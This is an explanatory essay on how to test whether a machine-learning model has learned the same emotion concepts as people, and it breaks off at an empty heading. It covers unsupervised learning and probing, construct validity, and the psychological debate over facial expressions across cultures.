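# How to check whether a model has learned the same concept people have: emotion recognition and its lessons for human values

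## What it would mean for a model and a person to share a concept

Affective computing means building machines that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. Most of these machines learn from examples that people have labelled with words like "angry" or "happy", and engineers judge them by how often their answers match the labels. But some machine-learning systems form groups without any labels, and a few of those groups look much like human concepts. For example, a system might sort pictures of faces into groups, one of which looks to everyone like the happy faces. Whether that group captures the human concept of happiness is partly a question about measurement. The answer also matters outside emotion recognition, because some proposals for building AI systems that act on human values depend on those systems having the concepts people use to state their values.

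*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) describes a real system of this kind. Two neural networks compete during training: a generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator is trained to tell those pictures from real photographs. Chen and colleagues added a short code c to the generator's random input z, and rewarded the generator when a further network could recover the code from the finished picture G(z, c). This reward pushes up the mutual information I(c; G(z, c)), the amount that the picture reveals about the code. A code with no visible effect would bring no reward, so training pushes each code towards some visible way in which faces differ. They ran the system on 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with ten codes of ten values each and no labels. One code came to control hairstyle, part of another controlled glasses, and a third changed the expression. Chen and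 colleagues captioned the pictures from this third code "roughly ordered from stern to happy".

They chose the words "stern" and "happy", and presumably the order too, since codes of this type have no built-in order. Nothing in the training separated happiness from smiling, or from other expressions celebrities make for photographers.

### How such systems learn

In supervised learning, people supply the right answer for each training example, and the system adjusts its internal numbers to reproduce those answers. These answers are called reference labels, or often "ground truth" among engineers. In unsupervised learning, there are no supplied answers, and the system looks for structure in the data, such as which items cluster together. Language models like Claude or GPT learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of writing. Nobody has to label that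 writing, because the text already contains the next token.

As any of these systems processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. A representation is a pattern in that activity that varies with some property of the input. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each input becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find that a property varies along a line in that space, and they call the line a direction. A probe estimates the property from the activity, using either a simple classifier or a measurement of how far along the direction a point lies. In steering, a researcher adds some amount of the direction to the activity during the computation and observes how the output changes. When Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Claude Sonnet 4.5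 with a "blissful" direction while it processed descriptions of certain activities, the model's preference for those activities rose.

A static word embedding is much cruder, with one fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. "Bank" therefore gets the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averages of these lists reproduce a good part of the evidence for emotion concepts in language models, which makes static embeddings a useful baseline.

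### Where people supply the labels

To say that a model learned a concept "without emotion labels" is a claim only about its training. People can still supply labels later, when they locate the concept inside the trained model and when they name what they found.

With the celebrity faces, people supplied words only at the naming step. Chen and colleagues also ran their system on handwritten digits, where a ten-valued code sorted the images with 5% error. The sorting used no labels, but to calculate the error rate, someone had to match each of the ten groups to a digit and know which digit each image showed.

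Sofroniew and colleagues, by contrast, used labels to find the directions. They had the model write stories in which a character feels each emotion on a list of 171 emotion words, then averaged the model's activity over the stories for each word. The list fixed in advance which directions they could find. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) shows how much the use of labels matters. It studied seven open language models on 36,308 Reddit comments, each with one of 28 labels (27 emotions plus neutral). When Iyer and colleagues clustered the models' activity without the labels, the cleanest division was into two groups, largely positive and largely negative. When they trained probes with the labels, they could recover much finer emotions from the same activity. Even the clustering had some human guidance, since the prompt had asked the model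 to identify the emotion.

Language models also blur the line between labelled and unlabelled training. Nobody attaches emotion labels to the training text, but the people who wrote it constantly name emotions, in phrases like "she was furious" and "I'm so happy for you". Predicting "furious" after a description of a slammed door is very close to supervised emotion labelling, with the author of the passage as the labeller. So if a language model and its users agree about which situations are sad, the agreement could come from some structure in human emotion or just from how people talk about it, even though the model had no labelled dataset. The network that Chen and colleagues trained on faces had no words to learn from, which makes its stern-to-happy code a more interesting discovery, though a less impressive match.

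### Five tests of sameness

Once a tester has a candidate (a group of faces, a cluster or a direction), five kinds of evidence bear on whether it is the human concept. The candidate may classify cases as people do, and it may still do so on new kinds of case. Its similarities to other concepts may match the similarities people see between those concepts and their own. It may play the same causal role as the human concept, or refer to the same thing in the world. A candidate can match the human concept in any one of these ways and still be a different concept.

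Engineers usually measure how often a model agrees with people on cases, but a model can score well on this measure without having learned the same concept. Suppose smiling and happiness agree in 950 of 1,000 photographs. In the other 50, somebody is smiling without being happy or happy without smiling. A detector that perfectly detects smiles and responds to nothing else scores 95% as a happiness detector. In general, it scores 1 − d, where d is the share of photographs in which smiling and happiness differ. On a new set in which they differ half the time, the same detector scores 50%, no better than guessing at random. In the original set, a tester can tell which property the detector responds to only from the 50 photographs in which the two differ, and a random sample of 20 photographs has a better than one-in-three chance of including none of them.

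Something close to this has happened with real faces. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, asked 15 people to describe a frustrating experience and encouraged them to show their frustration. In 90% of these acted cases, the participants did not smile. They then had 27 other people fill out a web form that kept rejecting their entries and ended with nearly impossible CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to screen out bots. In 90% of these natural cases, the participants smiled, though they reported significant frustration. A detector that took every smile for delight would therefore mistake frustration for delight in 10% of the acted cases and 90% of the natural ones.

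In Hoque and colleagues' study, people who watched the videos did worse than chance at recognising the frustrated smiles, while a classifier that tracked how each smile unfolded over time told frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy. If a model must give the "same verdicts as people" looking at the face, the more accurate detector fails the test. Hoque and colleagues could tell that it was more accurate only because they also knew the situation and had the participants' own reports.

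*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few well-chosen questions can test whether a student has grasped a concept because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so one question reveals the misunderstanding. Let f be any way of deciding which cases fall under a concept, f\* the correct way, and F_h the set of ways humans actually do it. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must equal f\* everywhere. This guarantee covers only members of F_h, so a model that sorts cases in a way no human would may answer every question in S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere.

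Mancoridis and colleagues found this in seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The models defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and their accuracy at judging examples was slightly closer to chance than to perfect. Those rates are a poor guide to current models, but the logical point doesn't depend on them, and it applies to any exam written for people.

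The natural fix is to test the model on new kinds of cases. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Testing it on more photographs of wolves in snow would never expose the mistake, but a photograph of a wolf on a lawn might. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) applies this idea to puzzles built around simple concepts such as "above and below", with ten queries for each task. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, solved at least one query in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%, so a test with one query per task would have greatly overstated its grasp of the rules.

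This is the most useful of the five tests, but it depends on the tester to think of cases like the lawn. There are always more kinds of case to try, and as they get stranger, people agree less about the right verdict, until there is no human standard for the model to match.

Comparing similarity structure may reduce the need for hand-picked cases, but it can miss a model that has two concepts reversed. A researcher checks whether the distances between the model's representations match people's judgments, for example whether fear is close to nervousness and far from joy. These distances are purely relational. If misery, calm and joy sit at equal intervals along a line, swapping misery and joy leaves every distance unchanged, so a model with the two reversed would pass. Richer sets of concepts are less symmetrical, so a swap is more likely to change the distances. *A Unifying Framework for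 Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the more general objection that similarity comparisons do not identify which features two systems share. Rane and colleagues add that even a good match leaves open whether the model uses the concept as people do.

Comparing causal roles directly tests how a concept is used. In people, fear follows from perceived danger and leads to avoidance, and steering lets a researcher check whether a "fear" direction has comparable causes and effects in a model. A positive result can still mislead, because a direction that only made words like "terror" more likely would also produce frightened-sounding text. Researchers must also decide how finely to describe the role. For example, fear speeds up the heart in people, which can't happen in a language model. Whether that is a difference in the concept or only in the physical system depends on what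 fear is, and psychologists dispute the emotion categories themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional emotions" that may work quite differently from human ones.

That leaves reference, the thing in the world that a concept is about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both hold the same beliefs and draw the same inferences about what they call "water", but they are talking about different substances. Two concepts can therefore match in verdicts, similarities and inferences and still refer to different things.

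Conversely, a speaker can refer to something while knowing almost nothing true about it, and this bears more directly on models. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats this, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his belief fits Gödel. Likewise, most people can refer to elms and to beeches without being able to tell them apart. The word's history in a community of speakers, along with a readiness to defer to experts, secures the reference. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model trained on that community's text may inherit the reference in the same way, though they don't claim to have settled it.

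Others think inheritance requires more. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that on Saul Kripke's account, which helped found this tradition, a speaker who borrows a word's referent must intend to use the word as others do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that inheritance could connect a model's words to earlier human uses but finds that this leaves something underdescribed. The dispute matters less to a tester than it may seem, because if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's word "fear" can refer to fear even if the model is as ignorant of fear as Luke is of Peano. Passing this test is therefore very little evidence of competence. It is also hard to see how the test would apply to the stern-to-happy code, which had no word attached, and so no history to inherit, until Chen and colleagues wrote the caption.

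### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem long before anyone looked inside a neural network. They try to measure constructs such as anxiety, intelligence and anger, which nobody observes directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to argue that a test has construct validity when no available standard for checking it is fully trustworthy.

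Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an invented test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. Once somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become possible. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat over exams. The investigator therefore collects more evidence. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how much painful shocks disrupt thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, though a test of ambition ought to correlate with both. Cronbach and Meehl base the argument on what they call a nomological network rather than on any single correlation. The network is the set of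 laws that relate a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

The network can even justify replacing the standard it started from. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feel of hot and cold. Thermometers turned out to give more regular results than touch, and a theory of heat explained why, so nobody now rejects a thermometer because a room feels warmer than it reads. An emotion detector could in principle become more reliable than its human raters in the same way, and the classifier of frustrated smiles was a small step in that direction. But we would need support from the rest of the network, not just disagreement with the raters, to trust the detector over them.

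*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this framework into computing. It argues that engineers tend to confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the particular procedure used to measure it. Of the seven aspects of validity it distinguishes, two matter most here. Convergent validity means that a measurement agrees with other, already validated measurements of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that the measurement isn't capturing a different construct by accident, so it should correlate with measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related.

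Their discriminant example comes from American health care. Several systems chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost, assuming that cost reflects need. In one of them, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, fewer than expected given known racial disparities in health. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. The system could predict costs very well and still be a bad measure of need.

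The smile detector fails in this way. Happiness and smiling agree in 95% of the 1,000 photographs, so a true happiness detector should also agree with smiling 95% of the time. The smile detector agrees with smiling 100% of the time, which reveals that it is detecting smiles instead. Its convergent evidence could still look strong, especially if the tester compares it with other detectors that learned from posed photographs. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures that share a flaw gives a false sense of security. Repeating the test wouldn't expose the flaw either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' work, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. The smile detector's error is systematic, so the detector can be perfectly reliable, giving the same answer every time, without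 measuring happiness.

On this view, validity is always a matter of degree, which suits the five tests better than a verdict of "same" or "different" would. Public validation also requires people to hold roughly the same theory of the concept. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

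### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues think a machine's concepts must match people's before anyone tries to give it human values. Their position paper reports no experiment, but illustrates the problem with a young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one. The child believes the tall glass now holds more. Even if the child and the adult both want fair shares, they will disagree about what is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume. If a machine's concepts differ from people's by this much or more, agreeing on a goal like "be fair" or "make people happy" does little to ensure that both mean the same thing by it. The common method of instilling preferences by training a model on human ratings of its behaviour may not help either, because nobody knows whether the ratings change the model's concepts or only its behaviour.

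The example also shows that the priority is not absolute. If the adult pours and the child chooses, the child takes the tall glass, the adult knows the shares are equal, and both are content. Some values can be upheld despite a mismatch in concepts if the procedure is right. How much two parties must share depends on what they are trying to agree about and whether each can check the outcome for itself.

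Rane and colleagues argue that fluent speech is not enough to show that a model's concepts match a person's. Their reason comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit sits in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage of a rabbit", and everything the speaker does will fit all three. Rane and colleagues conclude that we should judge whether two parties understand each other by their shared conceptual structure, not by their linguistic performance. But looking inside the model does not seem to remove Quine's problem, because a direction that varies with rabbits also varies with undetached rabbit parts.

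The standard they propose is modest in practice. They would find out what one person can reasonably assume another understands by a word, then hold machines to at least that. They want stronger proof from a machine than from a person, because the machine lacks the body and the experiences that let people take so much about each other for granted. The plan is clear enough for "apple", since two people can understand each other even if one pictures a sweet red apple and the other a sour green one. But they concede that even two people with all that shared experience may not have the same concept of a word like "love" or "democracy".

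## Whether people share one concept of each emotion

We can test whether a model has the human concept of fear only if people share one, and psychologists disagree about whether they do. Some think fear is much the same thing in everyone. Others think the word covers many different states, and that cultures and individuals draw its boundaries differently. Most of the evidence concerns the facial expressions people make when they are afraid and how other people interpret them.

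### Three theories of emotion

Basic emotion theory holds that some emotions are evolved kinds, each with a characteristic expression and bodily responses. The American psychologist Paul Ekman made the theory famous with six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each has a prototype, a typical set of facial movements. In anger, the brows draw down, the eyes widen and the lips tighten. Ekman and his followers think anger tends to produce this face and other influences then modify it, such as an effort to hide the anger, or a culture's "display rules" about which emotions to show to whom.

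Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and others have expanded the theory well beyond six facial expressions. They propose more than twenty distinct expressions, including ones for pride, embarrassment and awe, and they count the voice and posture as well as the face. In Cowen and Keltner's version, semantic space theory, emotions lie in a space with many dimensions, where one emotion can shade into another and people can feel blends. But they think categories such as awe and fear explain more about this space than broad properties such as pleasantness do.

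Constructionists think emotions start from something much less specific. James Russell describes a background feeling with two properties, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). An unpleasant, activated state can become fear in one situation and anger in another, depending on how the person makes sense of it. Lisa Feldman Barrett adds that people make sense of it with concepts they have learned, largely from their culture. On her view, no pattern in the face, body or brain is common to all cases of anger, and there is no reason to expect one. Siegel and colleagues (2018), who share this view, note that a person might get angry when another driver cuts them off, their partner has been unfaithful, or a restaurant overcooks their fish. Different facial and bodily responses are useful in each situation. On this view, a category like anger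 is a population of varied instances that people group together by using the concept.

Appraisal theory emphasizes how a person evaluates what is happening, including whether it is new, whether it threatens something they want, whether somebody caused it, and whether they can cope with it. Roughly, anger follows when a person blames somebody for blocking a goal, and fear when a person sees a threat and doubts they can handle it. *Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2019) lists appraisals as one group of features of an emotion, alongside physical features such as heart rate and affective ones such as valence. Some appraisal theorists link single facial movements to single appraisals, so a lowered brow might go with any obstacle, whether or not the person is angry.

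### How often the predicted faces appear

Basic emotion theory makes the most testable prediction of the three, and five researchers from different theoretical traditions set out to check it. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on the six classic emotions. They pointed out that anyone who reads anger from a scowl is estimating p(anger | scowl), the probability of anger given the scowl. They set four conditions for trusting such an inference:

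- **Reliability:** people who are angry usually scowl.
- **Specificity:** people who are not angry rarely scowl.
- **Generalisability:** both of these hold across studies, situations and populations.
- **Validity:** independent evidence shows that the person really is angry.

For the first two, they used thresholds that earlier researchers had proposed. A rate of 70–90% is strong evidence, 40–69% is moderate and 20–39% is weak.

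Studies of people's facial movements mostly found weak reliability. The largest meta-analysis available to Barrett and colleagues covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. People scowled roughly 30% of the time when they were angry. In one study that filmed families at home over four days, children scowled 16% of the time and raised their voices 42% of the time during quarrels, reprimands and other situations likely to make them angry. When experimenters held one-year-olds' arms to make them angry, 24% of the infants made the face predicted for anger and 54% made the face predicted for surprise.

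Happiness is the easiest case on most measures, but it has the same problem. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips and is often taken as the sign of real happiness. All eight were interacting with someone. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners produced one. A detector that relied on this smile would have missed most of the happy athletes.

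Specificity was harder to judge, because most studies didn't report how often people made the predicted face when they felt something else. Researchers almost never addressed validity. No objective measure, in the body or the brain, reliably separates one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same. So to decide whether a participant is afraid, experimenters ask, or they assume that something like a snake is frightening. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the studies measure agreement between human judgments.

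This last point is a problem for both sides. If nobody can measure fear well, a weak link between fear and the fear face might be partly due to measurement error. In the standard formula psychologists use for this, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures (here meaning freedom from random error). If the true correlation between feeling and face were .50 and each measure had a reliability of .6, the observed correlation would be .30.

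In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, the fullest meta-analysis of the question, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) conclude that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal". When they counted only complete predicted expressions, which trained coders had scored muscle by muscle, the average effect size for co-occurrence was .13. It rose to .23 when they also accepted partial expressions and other scoring systems. The correlation between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it averaged .30. Disgust had the strongest link to its predicted expression, and surprise had the weakest.

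Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, accept the numbers but disagree with the conclusion drawn from them. They calculate that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They are right that an effect of this size would count as a success in most of their field, and it is good evidence that emotions are related to these facial expressions. But a correlation of .30 means that the two measures share 9% of their variance, which is much too little to read one person's emotion from one face.

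### Actors and detailed scenes

Many of these studies tested only one kind of case for each emotion, which is one reason to distrust them. An experimenter might say "your cousin has just died, and you feel very sad" and ask for the matching face. People who pose an emotion on such a cue produce the predicted face far more often than people who feel it. Similarly, participants who acted out frustration in a study by Hoque and colleagues rarely smiled, while those who were really frustrated usually did.

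Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used richer material. A photographer had given 155 professional actors short scenes to play, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Le Mau and colleagues took 604 of the photographs. They had 839 people rate the written scenes, without the pictures, for 13 emotions, and used the ratings to assign each scene to one emotion. Three trained coders recorded which facial movements each actor had made. The researchers then compared each face with the prototype for its emotion, using a match score:

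m = 2 × (movements in both) / (movements in the actor's face + movements in the prototype)

The score m is 1 when the actor's movements are identical to the prototype's and 0 when they have none in common. If each has four movements and they share two, m is 0.5.

The median score was below 0.4 for most emotions. It was 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for fear and surprise, and 0.63 for awe, though awe had only two scenes. Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and about half of all their scowls were in scenes about something other than anger. Specificity was worse among the 444 most intense scenes, where basic emotion theory suggests expressions should be clearest.

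These results are less damaging to basic emotion theory than they look. Le Mau and colleagues graded the match scores against the same thresholds as before, but earlier researchers had designed those thresholds for the percentage of people who pick a given label. A 40% overlap between two sets of muscle movements isn't equivalent to 40% of people agreeing. Disagreement between coders also limits how high a score could go. When two coders scored the same photograph, their records matched at a median of 0.71 overall and only 0.57 for the fear scenes. The actors' 0.44 match with the fear prototype looks fairly good compared with 0.57. The same defence doesn't work for anger, where the coders matched at 0.71.

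The scowling figures also show how a real association can still be a poor guide. About 21% of the scenes (128 of 604) were about anger, so learning that an actor was scowling raised the chance of an anger scene from 21% to about 50%. That is a lot of information. But most people are angry much less than 21% of the time. On the same figures, actors scowled in roughly 8% of the other scenes. If we apply these rates to a person who is angry 5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives:

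p(anger | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

About five in six scowls would then mean something other than anger. An emotion detector could have the same accuracy on angry faces, and on non-angry faces, in both settings and still be far less trustworthy in the second.

Le Mau and colleagues also grouped the scenes by clustering the ratings instead of using the 13 categories. They used 80 clusters, the number that made the faces within each cluster most similar. Of the 34 clusters whose faces were at least moderately similar, one resembled the predicted face for fear, another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise, and the rest did not resemble any classic prototype. This fits the constructionist idea that situations are more finely divided than emotion words, but I would not put much weight on it because ten of the twelve most consistent clusters held only two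 to four faces.

Their evidence about observers is more convincing. They had one group rate each face alone and another rate it together with its scene. Ratings of face and scene together correlated .84 with ratings of the scene alone and .66 with ratings of the face alone (both medians), so the observers relied more on the situation than on the face. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of a woman's face that takes on a quite different meaning once the reader learns that it shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open.

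### What people read into faces

For decades, the best evidence that people share emotion concepts came from experiments in which they matched photographs of faces to emotion words. Barrett and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 87 such studies, with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Depending on the emotion, people chose the predicted word 72–93% of the time for faces from their own culture and 58–88% of the time for faces from other cultures. By the usual thresholds, this is strong or nearly strong support for the theory.

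However, almost all of these studies gave participants a short list of words to choose from. Someone who sees a scowl and must choose between happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust and anger may choose anger by elimination, even if "puzzled" or "determined" seems to fit better. People often choose those other words when researchers offer them, and agreement falls when researchers offer no words. In a study with speakers of several languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi and Arabic, participants named the predicted emotion for 25–49% of the faces closest to the six prototypes.

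Participants may also have learned the "right" answers from films and photographs, so researchers have worked hard to reach people with little exposure to them. In an early study, Ekman read stories to members of the Fore, in Papua New Guinea, and asked them to show how their faces would look. American students had mixed success in recognising these poses, according to the figures in Barrett and colleagues. Thirty-four students watched films of nine Fore participants and chose from six words, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. They were right 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. A 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, still repeats the usual account that American participants recognised the poses with high accuracy.

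Maria Gendron and her colleagues have since worked with two groups in Africa. They asked 65 Himba, from remote communities in Namibia, to sort photographs of posed faces into piles however they chose. The piles did not match the six predicted emotions. The Himba could tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, but they often described a face by what the person was doing. For example, they might call a wide-eyed, gasping face "looking".

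The Hadza of northern Tanzania still hunt and gather much of their food, in an environment like the one in which many researchers think human emotions evolved. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies with them. In the first, 43 people labeled faces in their own words. They called scowling faces angry 65% of the time and smiling faces happy 44% of the time, both better than chance, but they also often used "angry" for frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces. In the second, 54 people heard a short story about an emotion and chose which of two faces went with it. They did better than chance only when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Participants who had been to school or who spoke Swahili chose the predicted faces more consistently, as one would expect if people learn the pairings through contact with other cultures.

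Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, consistently read the gasping "fear" face as a threat to attack. Cultures that share a lot of media can differ too. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026) reports that people in Western societies tend to associate broad smiles with competence, while people in Eastern societies may associate them with naivety or incompetence.

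These findings show that people disagree about faces, but they are weaker evidence that people disagree about emotions. Someone who hears a story about a man meeting a dangerous animal may understand that he is afraid without expecting him to make a gasping face. Under the five tests of sameness, the Hadza and American participants might agree on which situations are frightening and on what frightened people do next, and differ only on one visible sign. The Himba findings suggest a somewhat deeper difference, in whether people treat a face as a sign of an inner state at all. Constructionists have more direct evidence from language. Some languages have no single word for an emotion that English names, and some have emotion words with no English equivalent, such as *liget*, an exuberant, collective aggression.

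### The case for many shared expressions

*Mapping the Passions*, a reply by Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Keltner published alongside the 2019 review, argued that Barrett and colleagues had tested the wrong theory. Six fixed faces could be poor signs of six emotions even if expressions in general are good signs of emotion. People may signal dozens of emotions, using blends of facial movements, the voice and the body. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* mentions two examples from the reply, smiles of embarrassment and sympathetic sounds. A test built on six facial prototypes would classify the smiles as happiness and miss the sounds.

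Barrett and colleagues looked at emotion categories beyond the six and found nothing that weakened their conclusions, but they found more than ten times as many publications on the six as on a comparable set of others. So the reply seems right that the review has much stronger evidence against a distinctive facial expression for each of six emotions than for each of twenty.

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues then tried to supply the missing evidence in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, published in *Nature* in 2021. They trained a neural network to recognise 16 expressions, among them awe, concentration, pain and triumph, and ran it on 6 million videos from 144 countries. Other networks identified the context of each video, such as a wedding or a sports match, using the video's content in one experiment and the text people had written about it in another. Each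 expression had its own typical contexts. For example, awe tended to occur with fireworks and triumph with sporting competitions. These associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

This study avoids two of the main weaknesses of the older research, because the people in the videos weren't asked to pose or given a list of emotion words. But the study still relied on emotion words, since the network had learned its 16 categories from human raters, who were English speakers in India. When it labels a face "triumph", that means those raters would have called it triumph. A network trained on one group's labels can't be used to find out whether people elsewhere understand the same face differently. If it had been given the gasping faces of Trobriand Islanders, it would presumably have labeled them all fear or surprise.

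But the main result doesn't depend on the names. If we called the categories "face type 1" to "face type 16", the same types of face would still appear in similar contexts around the world. Unfamiliar labels or a mistaken theory of emotion on the raters' part would not produce that pattern by themselves, but clues from the context could. If raters or the network had picked up on a helmet or a stadium, "triumph" would go with sport in every region whatever people's faces were doing. The second experiment took the context from written text, so the faces couldn't influence the network judging the context. This does less to stop the context from influencing how the faces are judged, because a stadium may still be visible behind a face when the caption mentions sport.

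Even if the association is real, it links faces to situations and doesn't establish what anyone felt. A constructionist can accept that people at sports matches everywhere have reasons to make similar faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, one of two 2024 studies that address this gap, used 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos. The participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, also reported what they felt. Their reports varied along 21 dimensions, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 of these. Participants in Japan and the West often made similar movements at different intensities for similar experiences. The study also found "massive individual differences in experience", and predicting a dimension better than chance is much easier than telling what one person feels.

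*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* had people in six countries judge expressions in their own languages, so that a neural network could learn separately what a face meant in each country. It found 28 dimensions of expression. Twelve emotion concepts, including anger, fear, pain, boredom and triumph, matched their closest translations in all six countries. Four more matched closely but not exactly; for instance, an expression that meant contemplation in some countries meant doubt in others. Another five dimensions were consistent everywhere but not statistically significant in Ethiopia.

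This answers the objection about labels better than anything in the video study, because each country supplied its own labels. It doesn't answer the Hadza findings, since people who take part in such large studies have usually seen plenty of films and photographs from elsewhere. The two bodies of evidence come from two fairly small groups of researchers. Barrett worked on the review, the study of actors and the research with the Himba and Hadza, while Cowen and Keltner produced most of the large studies on the other side. The groups differ in methods as much as in theory. The first mostly asks whether a given face is enough to identify an emotion, and the second whether faces carry any information about many emotions. The first group answers no and the second yes. These answers are compatible, and I think both are probably correct.

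### What each view means for a tester

If basic emotion theory is right, someone testing a model for the concept of fear is looking for one category. Different people should give much the same clearest examples of it, so it makes sense to start with prototypes and to treat a frightened person's smile as disguised fear. Under newer versions of the theory, the test also needs enough categories. A model that separates awe from surprise would seem to make mistakes if "surprise" were the only suitable answer available.

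A constructionist would say that testing with prototypes favors the wrong model. A model that groups scowling faces tightly together will do very well on posed photographs, but it has learned a stereotype of anger. The tester should use as wide a variety of angry people as possible, including some who laugh or go quiet, along with people who scowl because they are concentrating. The model should group the angry people together even though their faces have little in common, which it can do only if the test includes their situations. When human judges disagree about a case, there may be no fact about which of them is right, so the tester should compare the model with the full range of their answers, not just the majority.

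Appraisal theory suggests a more controlled test, in which the tester keeps the event the same and changes one evaluation of it at a time. If a neighbour breaks a window by accident in one version of a story and on purpose in another, a model with the human concept should predict more anger in the second. This test works even if anger has no typical facial expression.

If emotion concepts differ between cultures, "the human concept of fear" is ambiguous, and the tester has to say whose concept the model should match. The same model could agree well with Americans and badly with the Hadza, and averaging the two scores would hide this. People within one society also disagree. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that normal adults are about 80% accurate on perhaps the most standard set of photographs. A model that scored 100% on that set would match the answer key better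 than most people do, but it might not share their concept.

Valence seems the safest thing to test across cultures, since even participants with little outside contact could tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. It may also be the easiest test for a model to pass. When Iyer and colleagues clustered language models' activity without labels, they found mainly a positive group and a negative one. A model could share this distinction with people everywhere and still lack any particular culture's concept of fear, because a scale from pleasant to unpleasant doesn't separate fear from anger or grief.

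## Checking how the emotion labels were made

Engineers usually test whether a model recognises anger by running it on a dataset of labelled faces and counting how often its answers match the labels. The people who build these datasets can label a face "anger" without finding out whether the person was angry. In some datasets, the label means that an experimenter asked the person to make an angry face. In others, it means that a stranger looked at a photograph from the internet and picked "anger" from a short list.

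### Five ways to label a face

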